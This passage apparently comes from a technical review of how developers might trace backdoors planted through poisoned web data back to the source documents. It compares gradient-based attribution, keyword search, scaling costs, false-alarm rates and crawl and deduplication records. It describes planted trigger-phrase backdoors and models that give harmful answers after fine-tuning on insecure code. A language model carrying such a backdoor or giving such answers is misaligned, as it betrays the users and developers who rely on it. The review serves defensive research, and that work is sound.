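The ranking reversed because the methods use different information. A gradient-based score multiplies three components, which describe the output the investigator wants to explain (here the wrong answer), how similarly the model processes the two prompts, and the direction in which the training example pushed the model's answer. Representation similarity uses only the second component.

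Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a poison example and an innocent example with the note both have a similarity of 0.9 to the failed prompt. Representation similarity cannot separate them. But the poison example pushed the model towards the wrong answer (+1) and the innocent one pushed it away (−1), so a score that includes the direction gives them 0.9 and −0.9. The direction is needed when innocent documents also contain the trigger; if only poison contains it, similarity alone is enough and the extra components may just add noise.

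A separate experiment in the paper supports this explanation. Li and colleagues planted wrong answers in the same kind of science questions, without a trigger. Plain representation similarity found them with an AUPRC of 0.100. Adding the two missing components raised the AUPRC to 0.984, but adding either one alone did not work.

Measuring the whole reply dilutes the planted answer, but this can't be the only reason gradient-based methods did so badly in the RepT test. Even with the whole reply, TracIn scored 0.481 in this test, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 in the RepT test. The other three methods stayed weak even when they measured the right token. TracIn's use of earlier checkpoints may explain the difference.

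Li and colleagues did not include RepT in this test. RepT uses a gradient from the reply, but only at the first token. The replies in this test begin with an explanation and end with the answer, so the first token might reveal little about which examples are poison.

They then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost the same as the 5.0% they got by removing all the poison. The 500 examples included 84.3% of the poison, and the roughly 78 poison examples left in the data were not enough to preserve the backdoor. About 78 of the removed examples were clean. If each had come from a different website, the developer's list would have included about 78 innocent owners.

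Retraining can also give misleading results. With LESS measured on the whole reply, the removed examples contained only 11.3% of the poison, about what chance would give. The backdoor's average success rate still fell to 62.0%, compared with 80.9% after removing random examples, though the three runs differed widely. A developer who retrained only once might mistake a chance drop for proof that it had found the poison.

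Results also vary by model. TracIn aimed at the answer token did nearly as well on Gemma 2 9B, with an AUPRC of 0.855. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.464, below representation similarity at 0.626. The backdoor was weaker in Llama and worked only 49.0% of the time.

All these scores also depend on tracing the right failure. When Li and colleagues used a prompt without the trigger, or traced the correct answer instead of the wrong one, no gradient-based method scored above 0.31. An investigator therefore needs a recorded prompt that set off the backdoor, the model's answer to it, and knowledge of which part of that answer is wrong. In the running example, that part would probably be the first few words of the recipe, where the answer switches from tax to soup.

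A text search would have been hard to beat in this experiment. Searching for the note alone would return all 500 poison examples and 500 innocent ones, for a precision of 50%. Searching for both the note and the review label would return exactly the 500 poison examples. The failed prompt contains both phrases, but the investigator would have to work out that both matter.

### Facts repeated across many documents

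Poison usually comes in many documents that teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of invented facts, called CATT, to see how this repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B on statements of these facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could not have learned the facts anywhere else, so for any question about a fact, attribution should identify the documents that state it.

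The main test used 50 facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. If N documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top N. Random ranking would score 2% at every N.

TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared once and less than 10% when each appeared in 50 documents. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 35% throughout. When Yu and colleagues added documents that looked like the test question but described a different function, TRAK's recall fell almost to zero. On a second set of facts, about invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method found more than 32%.

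BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, did well in all these settings. It favours documents that share rare words with the query, and the made-up function names were extremely rare. An unusual trigger phrase would help an investigator in the same way, as long as the poison contains it. Representation similarity did badly, perhaps because no training document used the format of the test questions.

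Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of the gradient-based methods partly to the standard score, which averages over the whole document even though the evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, such as the value that the function returns. A gardening page would have the same problem, because hundreds of tokens about roses would dilute the few that link the phrase to soup.

The other cause is the usual training loss, called cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the gradient of this loss is

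(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the negative log-odds is −log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so a token the model has learned very well contributes almost nothing to the score. This is the problem that Hammoudeh and Lowd found with whole examples, now at the level of single tokens. It may also help explain why repetition hurts, since more documents about a fact make the model more confident of it.

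The solution was to use the gradient of the negative log-odds instead and to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Yu and colleagues tested both changes on a simple gradient comparison, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top ten tokens, 0.35 with the negative log-odds, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

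The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall meant that they had removed the right documents. With the new loss, the fall for TRAK grew from 8% to 40%. Scoring only the top tokens made little further difference on this benchmark, and nobody can say in advance how many tokens to keep.

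CATT did not test backdoors, and every answer in it is a single token. But the effect of repetition is worrying for tracebacks, because an attacker who adds documents to make a backdoor more reliable may also make each one harder to find with standard scores. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor, five times the largest number CATT used for any one fact.

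### Influential text and relevant text

In the tests so far, researchers looked for poison or facts in fine-tuning data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained GPT-2-type models from scratch, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, to find out whether the text that influence functions pick out is related to the output.

They chose four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as the capital of Poland. For each, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the relevant sentences. They used only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the model the answer. Then they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences and checked the top ten.

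For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right pattern, but only 30% did for reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other results were related to the output but didn't state the fact. With Wikipedia and the K-FAC method, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. These sentences may well have affected the model, so it isn't necessarily a mistake to call them influential. But a traceback of the soup recipe could likewise lead to ordinary cookery sites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

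The scoring method produced some of the results. About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in very short text. They warn that errors in influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Keyword search with BM25 was less dependable than in CATT. It found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts, where the words were common. Part of the reason was the ranking method, which compares a true sentence with a false one that differs in a single word. Ranking by the true sentence alone improved BM25's results substantially.

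### Differences from a poisoned web crawl

The table compares the language-model tests with the largest pretraining run in which Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor. The RepT dataset size is a minimum, calculated from its 5% poison share and the 250 or more poison examples its results imply.

| Experiment | Model | Training data | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 2024 | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 40 to 250 examples | 8% to 50% |
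| RepT backdoor | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | At least 5,000 examples | 5% |
| Two-condition backdoor | Qwen3 8B | 5,000 examples | 10% |
| CATT, main test | Qwen3.5 4B | 50 to 5,000 documents | 1% or 2% per fact |
| Gibberish backdoor | 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The share of poison in the two-condition test is about 60,000 times the share in the gibberish experiment. TracIn's best result in the two-condition test put 84.3% of the poison in the top 500, but flagging those 500 would also wrongly flag about 1.7% of the innocent examples. In a web-scale corpus, that rate would again produce far more wrong flags than correct ones. An investigator could flag fewer documents and accept missing more of the poison, but no test here shows how accurate the top of the list would be when poison is that rare.

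The backdoor tests also start from a prompt that contains a working trigger. Because the poison is known, the researchers can see which method and which part of the reply score best. TracIn's AUPRC in the two-condition test ranged from 0.104 to 0.872 depending on that choice. Without known poison, an investigator would get several different lists and have no direct way to tell which was right.

Finally, researchers in these tests plant poison in the last stage of training and examine the model right afterwards. Web poison enters during pretraining, so attribution would have to trace the backdoor back through all the later stages. Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to the real problem because they traced outputs to pretraining text, but their models were small and had no later training. They also scored only a sample of the corpus, which in a real investigation might not include any poison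 pages.

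## Large runs: how much training data attribution can cover

Most of the backdoor tests on language models scored a few thousand training examples, but a pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents. To score that many, the developer has to calculate a gradient for every document, store it, and read it back for each new query. The developer also has to work with a curvature matrix that can be larger than the model.

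### Where the cost comes from

To get a document's gradient, the developer runs the document forward through the model and then backward, which takes about as much compute as training on it once. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) points out that doing this for a whole corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which at the time meant millions of dollars. A simple implementation would also repeat the calculation for every output under investigation.

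They tried two ways to reduce computation. First, they used a keyword search to find the 10,000 sequences with the most distinctive words in common with the query, and computed gradients only for those. This would miss poison like that in *Winter Soldier*, which shares almost no wording with the output. Second, they scored dozens of queries in a single pass, which is possible because a document's gradient doesn't depend on the query. An investigator with one backdoor has few queries, so gains less from this.

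Storing the gradients would avoid repeating the pass, but a full gradient has one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, a model with 7 billion weights would need 14 gigabytes per document, or about 53 petabytes for 3.8 million documents. Grosse and colleagues note that loading full gradients from disk takes longer than recalculating them.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves some of this space without approximation. A layer's gradient is a sum of products, one for each token, and each product combines the list of numbers that went into the layer with the list of gradients at its output. Storing these two lists for every token, for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, takes less space than storing the full gradient if the document has fewer than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, it takes a quarter of the space, which is still far too much for millions of documents.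 Large runs therefore shorten the gradients by random projection.

Even shortened gradients are slow to load. In their work on LoRIF, Li and colleagues timed LoGRA, an established projection method, on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences. Scoring 1,000 queries took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading gradients.

The curvature matrix grows even faster than the stored gradients, because it has a row and a column for every number in the shortened gradient. Each of GPT-2's largest layers has 768 × 3,072 weights. Shrinking each side by a factor of four leaves 147,456 numbers, so the matrix for one such layer has about 21.7 billion entries and takes about 87 gigabytes.

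A developer can avoid most of the storage by scoring each document as it is processed and keeping only the scores, but each new batch of queries then requires another full pass through the documents. The software in *Bergson* supports this method. In a GPT-2 test by Li and colleagues, EK-FAC worked this way, storing only 2.1 GiB but taking 20 hours for 487 queries. Methods that stored gradients took between three seconds and five minutes.

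### Smaller gradients and a smaller curvature matrix

LoRIF reduces storage and memory with two approximations. After projection, a layer's gradient is a table of numbers with d₂ rows and d₁ columns. LoRIF replaces the table with two lists, u and v, whose products approximate its entries:

table ≈ u · vᵀ

A 32 × 32 table has 1,024 entries, while the two lists have 64 numbers in total. For a 256 × 256 table, the count falls from 65,536 to 512.

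This discards a lot of information. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the two lists kept between 31% and 39% of the table's squared size, depending on the type of layer. But it saves enough space to use a much larger table, and Li and colleagues found that a rough copy of a large table usually gave better scores than an exact copy of a small one.

LoRIF keeps the curvature only in the r directions in which the training gradients vary most. It divides the part of the score along each of these directions by σ² + λ, where σ² is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping term. In all other directions, it ignores the curvature and divides by λ alone. With r = 4,096, LoRIF needs about 604 million numbers for the curvature of the GPT-2 layer above, instead of 21.7 billion.

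Li and colleagues could not calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for their largest models, because retraining a large model on many subsets of its training data would take far too much compute. They instead used the tail-patch score, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In the original version, researchers train the finished model for one more step on a single highly ranked document and measure how much the probability of the output rises. They average this increase over the top ten documents and all the queries.

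Li and colleagues trained on all the top documents in a single step, using 8 documents for Olmo 3 and 48 for Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. They also used different learning rates for the two models, so the scores are comparable only within each model. The training data was 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 and 3.8 million for Apertus, with long examples cut short.

| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Stored gradients | Time for 1,000 queries | Preparation |
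|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, LoGRA | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 68 hours |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF (small) | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s | 68 hours |
| Olmo 3 7B, LoRIF (large) | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s | 72 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoGRA | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF (small) | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s | 186 hours |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF (large) | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 200 hours |

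LoRIF needs less storage and answers queries faster, but it does not shorten the gradient pass. That pass took 195 of the 200 hours in the last row, on two H200 graphics processors.

A tail-patch score measures whether more training on a document would make the output more likely, not whether the document caused the output. A model that has memorised a poison page has little left to learn from it, so another training step on that page might barely change the output. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the score is meaningful, from two tests that did not involve a backdoor. On GPT-2, gradient-based methods with a higher tail-patch score also had a higher LDS. In a small direct test, they removed 50 training examples one at a time and retrained the model repeatedly. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's scores and 0.36 with LoGRA's.

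The methods that can handle large datasets tend to be the least accurate. *Bergson* compares four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC, which follows the whole training run exactly, had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates the run from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses its gradients, scored 0.18.

### A million examples in an hour

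*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the gradient pass itself. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, keeps LoRIF's two lists but drops the curvature correction, so the score is a plain comparison of gradients. It also runs the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the model. In a preliminary test, two blocks gave noticeably worse results, and six or eight gave little improvement over four.

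With a small model (0.6 billion parameters), SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

To test accuracy, Reddy and colleagues used emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues collected such answers from two of these models, one Qwen and one Mistral. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how well their gradients aligned with those of the harmful answers.

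The reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A text search could not have made this connection, because the code contains no generally harmful statements. But half the examples in the test were insecure code, and the behaviour had no trigger. The speed and accuracy results also come from different set-ups. Reddy and colleagues measured the AUC with gradients from the misaligned models themselves, and the Mistral model has 24 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the model in the speed test. They also found that one model's gradients do not always work for tracing another model's responses.

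They then used the small model's gradients to clean Tulu 3, removing the 20% of examples that aligned best with a set of unsafe answers. After a Qwen model was trained on the rest, one kind of automated attack succeeded against it 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on everything. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe made almost no difference (47.3%). The gradients evidently carried useful information, but the method removed about 188,000 examples, far too many for a list of suspected examples.

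### Runs on pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. From the spread of the scores, they estimated that scanning about 5 million sequences would, for most queries, find as many highly influential sequences as their keyword search had. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

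Sampling is riskier when only a few hundred documents caused the backdoor. If 250 of a corpus's 260 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10 million would include about ten of them. Ten would be enough to identify the source if all the poison came from one gardening site, but if it were scattered over many sites, the sample would miss most of those sites.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for about 80 questions per model, roughly as many questions as they could hold gradients for in memory. When they searched the 500 most influential documents for each factual question, they found the answer for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

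This study comes close to a real investigation in one respect, because Ruis and colleagues traced answers from fine-tuned models to pretraining documents. To do this, they had to assume that fine-tuning needed no curvature correction of its own. Nobody has tested that assumption on a backdoor that emerges only after fine-tuning, like the one Hu and colleagues planted.

Chang and colleagues appear to have done the largest gradient-based attribution run on pretraining data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and scored all 365 million of its passages, or 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, rescales each gradient using the optimizer's statistics, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction and scales the result to a standard length. The stored gradients took 87 terabytes.

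The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a certain college is located. For 51.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, a good result with 365 million candidates. BM25, the keyword search, reached 84.5%. But TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model, with a tail-patch score of 2.11% compared with 0.83% for BM25.

As in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, the most influential passages often don't state the fact, and some are noise. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" was English, one of the top passages was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages.

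Chang and colleagues also show that a small test can be misleading. They scored each method by averaging, across facts, 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. TRAK, an older method, scored 0.401 when it had to find the correct sentence among 300 wrong ones, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. They attribute most of the drop to details of TRAK's design, and TrackStar still scored 0.365 on the full collection.

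Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid document gradients altogether. They divide the training examples into overlapping subsets and train a small add-on for each one, which shifts the model's predictions roughly as more training on that subset would. For a given query, they apply each add-on in turn and record how much the loss changes. They then look for individual effects that would explain these changes:

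y ≈ M · w

Here y lists the measured changes, w lists the unknown effects of individual examples, and M records which examples are in which subsets. The largest run had about 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets, so countless versions of w would fit the measurements. STRIDE chooses one in which nearly all the effects are zero.

That choice makes sense if only a few examples matter. In theory, finding k important examples among n takes a number of subsets proportional to k · ln(n/k). This value is about 617 for 50 examples. For 250 poison documents it is about 2,700, well over the 1,000 subsets that Dagli and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a constant, but it suggests that 1,000 subsets may be too few for a typical backdoor.

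Dagli and colleagues measured STRIDE's accuracy on pretraining data with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. They also applied it to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only to look at individual examples. For the 1.38-billion-parameter model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100, compared with an estimated 52 hours for LoGRA. It also had the best LDS of the methods compared, at 0.167, followed by 0.128 for GTE, which only compares the meaning of texts, and 0.114 for LoGRA. Even the best score is low, though random variation between training runs may account for part of that.

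### Text search over trillions of tokens

Text search can cover far more data than gradient-based methods can. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all the training data of several OLMo models, from pretraining to the last stage of fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors.

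The speed comes from an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the system checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in the model's reply that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the web address the text came from, which an investigator needs for the next step and which attribution scores don't provide.

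A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it affected the model. Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat matching documents as causes of the output. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of maths problems in fine-tuning data, then looked for them with a method that compares texts. It found 89.8% of the copies that the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not, so finding a copy did not show whether the model had learned from it.

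OLMoTrace is also limited for tracing backdoors because it searches for passages from the reply, not the prompt. In the running example, it would search for the leek soup recipe. If a passage occurs in more than ten documents, the tool shows a random ten, so it would leave out most of the 100 gardening pages. An investigator would do better to search the same index directly for "copper teapot Thursday".

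Small changes to the wording can also defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method, because each new name broke up the matching text. On passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable, OLMoTrace did better than the other method.

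It is unclear in general when gradient-based methods beat keyword search. Yu and colleagues note that published benchmarks disagree, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways at once for anyone to tell why.

### Computing time and false alarms

The table lists the main runs by how much training data they covered.

| Run | Largest model (parameters) | Training data covered | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
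| OLMoTrace | 32 billion | 3.2 billion documents | All stages, text matching only |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 365 million passages | Full pretraining corpus |
| STRIDE, accuracy tests | 1.38 billion | 11.4 million examples | Pretraining |
| EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences | Sample of pretraining |
| EK-FAC, Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents | Sample of pretraining |
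| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million examples | Fine-tuning |
| SimpleLoRIF, speed test | 0.6 billion | 939,343 examples | Fine-tuning |

Software can already handle even larger models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues ran attribution on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. But each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the runs were a test of speed and memory.

The largest model in which Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor was trained on 260 billion tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 260 million documents, about 277 times the size of Tulu 3. SimpleLoRIF takes roughly an hour for each million or so examples, so it would need about 277 hours, or eleven and a half days, on the same eight processors. This assumes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of documents and that accuracy doesn't fall, which none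 of these runs has tested. It also assumes that gradients from a model with 0.6 billion parameters can trace a backdoor in one with 13 billion. If they can't, the developer would have to use the larger model, which would take perhaps 20 times as much computing time.

As a second illustration, suppose a method wrongly flags one innocent document in a million. Among 260 million documents, it would flag about 260 innocent ones. Even if it also caught all 250 poison documents, more than half of the flagged documents would be innocent. A team could read all 510 in a few days, so the list would still be a useful source of leads, but being on it would not be enough to show that a document was poison.

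No published test comes close to showing such a low rate. In the two-condition backdoor test, TracIn's best list included about 1.7% of the innocent examples. At that rate, the list would include about 4.4 million innocent documents in this corpus. Even if a method raises no false alarms on 5,000 clean documents, its true rate could still be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence), or about 156,000 documents in this corpus. Showing a rate of one in a million would take a test on about three million clean documents with no false alarms.

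SimpleLoRIF's better AUC, 0.865, would be far too low to pick out the 250 poison documents. If the scores of poison and clean documents followed bell curves of the same width, this AUC would put the two averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A cutoff strict enough to flag only one clean document in a million would then catch about 0.07% of the poison documents, most likely none of the 250. Real scores may behave differently, since Grosse and colleagues found that the highest influence scores are much more extreme than a bell curve would predict.

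A document can also score highly without contributing much to the behavior being traced. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment that used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small model. Removing the top-scored 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Some documents had scored highly only because of common function words or a few odd tokens. A later version that scored individual tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

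Computing does not look like the main obstacle at this size for a developer that can afford to train a large model, because TrackStar has already covered more documents than the illustration assumes. Larger corpora would be harder. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 37 times as many as TrackStar covered, and a full gradient pass would take roughly as much computation as training the model again. Storing gradients at TrackStar's size for the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take about 750 terabytes. That is expensive but possible for a large company, and infeasible for most outsiders.

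More computing power would not solve the accuracy problem. None of the large runs included a planted backdoor, so nobody knows how often these methods would find the poisoned documents in a full pretraining corpus, or how many harmless documents they would also flag.

A developer who knows the trigger could avoid part of the problem by searching the text first and calculating gradients only for the matches, much as Grosse and colleagues did with their 10,000 sequences. With 10,000 candidates, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce only about ten wrong flags. The rate might well be higher than usual, though, because every harmless document on the list would resemble the poison. The search would also miss any poison that doesn't contain the trigger phrase.

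## Audits of datasets: what scrape records keep

Attribution and text search both identify a document. The developer can trace it to its source only if the crawler recorded the fetch and every later step of data preparation kept the link to that record. The documentation of public crawls and open datasets describes what the records contain and shows which steps can break the link.

### What a crawler records

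Common Crawl stores the pages it fetches in large archive files, together with details of each request, and publishes indexes for finding a page in those files. Its *CDXJ Index* has one line for each capture of a page, with the address, the time of capture to the second, and a digest (a cryptographic hash of the content). The line also gives the name of the archive file and the record's starting position and length, so anyone can download that one record for free. The record includes the IP address of the server that supplied the page, which may help to identify the hosting company.

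In the documentation's example, the crawler captured one of Common Crawl's own pages twice within two days in October 2025, once with "www" in the address and once without, and the two digests differ. A digest therefore identifies one version of a page's content rather than the page. An investigator who knew only the page and the month could not tell which version a developer had trained on.

Common Crawl's *URL Index* holds similar information as a table for bulk searches. It was called the "Columnar Index" until June 2026 (Common Crawl, *The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index*, 2026). The table has columns for the registered domain, redirects and whether the stored content is incomplete. A developer who had traced one poison page to the gardening site could use the table to list every other page captured from that domain in the same crawl. Searching a month's table costs at most about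 $1.50 with the cloud service that the documentation describes. Following a site over several years means searching every month's table.

According to Common Crawl's errata, the indexes have no flag for incomplete content before crawl 2019-47, and one crawl lacks the status codes returned by servers. The missing flag matters when an investigator compares digests, because an incomplete file will not match a complete copy of the same page.

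The digest is a hash of the file as the server sent it, including menus and formatting code. The training document contains only the text the developer's software extracted from that file, so its hash will differ. To confirm that a training document came from a particular capture, an investigator has to download the stored record, run the same extraction software on it and compare the output with the training document.

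### What open datasets pass on

Datasets built from Common Crawl keep only some of this information. For each document, the *FineWeb Datasheet* lists an identifier, the crawl, the address, the date and time, and the archive file, but no digest or position in the file. An investigator can recover both by looking up the address and time in Common Crawl's index, so the omission does little harm as long as the index is available.

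The date is sometimes missing too. Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page covers a subset of FineWeb selected for educational content. Its sample rows, from a 2013 crawl, include addresses and archive file names, but the date field is empty. The archive file's name contains a timestamp from 16 May 2013, which gives an approximate date, and the original record should have the exact one.

Software can drop page addresses that were in the original data, as a loading script does for Dolma, the predecessor of the corpus behind Olmo 3. The data sheet from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2023) describes about 5.2 billion documents, 4.6 billion of them from Common Crawl. It states that the Wikipedia documents come with page addresses and that users can recover the raw data for each source. But the loading script, hosted on the dataset and model sharing site Hugging Face, outputs only an identifier, the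 text, a source label and two optional dates. A developer who saved only this output would have to match the identifiers against the original files to recover the addresses.

| Information | Common Crawl's indexes | FineWeb | Dolma loading script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time of capture | Yes | Yes, but empty in some rows | Two optional dates |
| Hash of the original file | Yes | No | No |
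| Name of the archive file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position in the archive file | Yes | No | No |

A developer with its own crawler has no public index to consult later, so anything it doesn't record during the crawl is probably lost.

### Deduplication

Filtering removes most pages but does not affect the records of those that remain. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents, and filters for spam, length, language and similar criteria left 38.8 billion. Deduplication is a bigger problem for tracing a backdoor, because the copy it keeps can come from a site other than the one that planted the text, even if the record of that copy is accurate.

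Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the remaining documents. They then removed near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers. These two steps reduced the collection to 9.8 billion documents, each representing an average of about four captures. Some of those captures were repeated visits to one page, and others were copies on different sites. Earlier datasets also contained many duplicates. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents in The Pile, an older text collection, that shared their text with at least one other document, forming 64.6 million groups.

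From each group of near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues kept the one with the latest crawl date. This suits a developer who wants current text, but an investigator usually needs the earliest copy. Suppose a blogger copies one of the gardening pages, trigger and recipe included, and the crawler finds the copy in June. Deduplication would then remove the attacker's March page from the corpus, and the remaining record would lead to the blogger. Even if nobody copied the page, a second crawl of the attacker's site in June would replace the March record and make the poison look three months newer.

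According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when two documents match, its pipeline removes the one that ranks lower by source priority, quality and fixed tie-breaking rules. If a well-regarded site had copied the attacker's page, the pipeline would probably keep that site's copy and remove the original. The pipeline also accepts some false matches to run faster, so it may remove a document that was not a copy.

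*K2-V2* (2025) describes removing exact copies with a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether a text has probably appeared before. The filter does not store the text or its address, so a match cannot be traced to the earlier document. The filter was set to a false-positive rate of 0.001, at which it would mistake about one new document in a thousand for a copy.

Near-copy detection also involves chance. FineWeb's method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and reduces them to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the documents share a proportion s of their sequences, the probability of a match is

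1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that the software matches two documents is about 5% if they are 50% similar, 77% if they are 75% similar, and 98.8% if they are 85% similar. It could therefore keep two lightly edited versions of a poison page, or keep one in place of the other. A developer would need the same input and settings to find out afterwards which documents the software had matched.

FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that Common Crawl captured in five crawls can appear five times, with five dates. These dates help an investigator work out when the poison first appeared. Repeat captures are common. Keeping only one document per address would have removed 71.5% of the tokens, according to the datasheet. FineWeb's makers tried this and rejected it because models trained on the result performed worse.

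Some developers who remove duplicates record how many copies each document had, mainly because the number may be a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), on a multilingual successor to FineWeb, describes storing this count with the copy that was kept. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a similar count for its dataset, TxT360. If the count for a flagged page is 40, the developer knows that the recorded address may be one of many, but not what the others are.

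The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that keeps more useful records. It counts how many crawls and domains a document appeared in, which distinguishes 40 visits to one page from copies on 40 sites. It also keeps several near-copies from each group instead of one, but it discards the rest, which could include the attacker's page.

An investigator can recover some of the missing addresses from the original crawl by searching the URL Index for a file's digest, which is the same for every byte-for-byte copy. A copy of the article in another site's page design has a different digest, so finding it would mean searching the text of the crawl.

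Storage cost is probably not the reason developers discard the addresses of duplicates. If an address, a time and a hash together take 150 bytes, keeping them for all 38.7 billion documents that entered Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 5.8 terabytes, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text left at the end.

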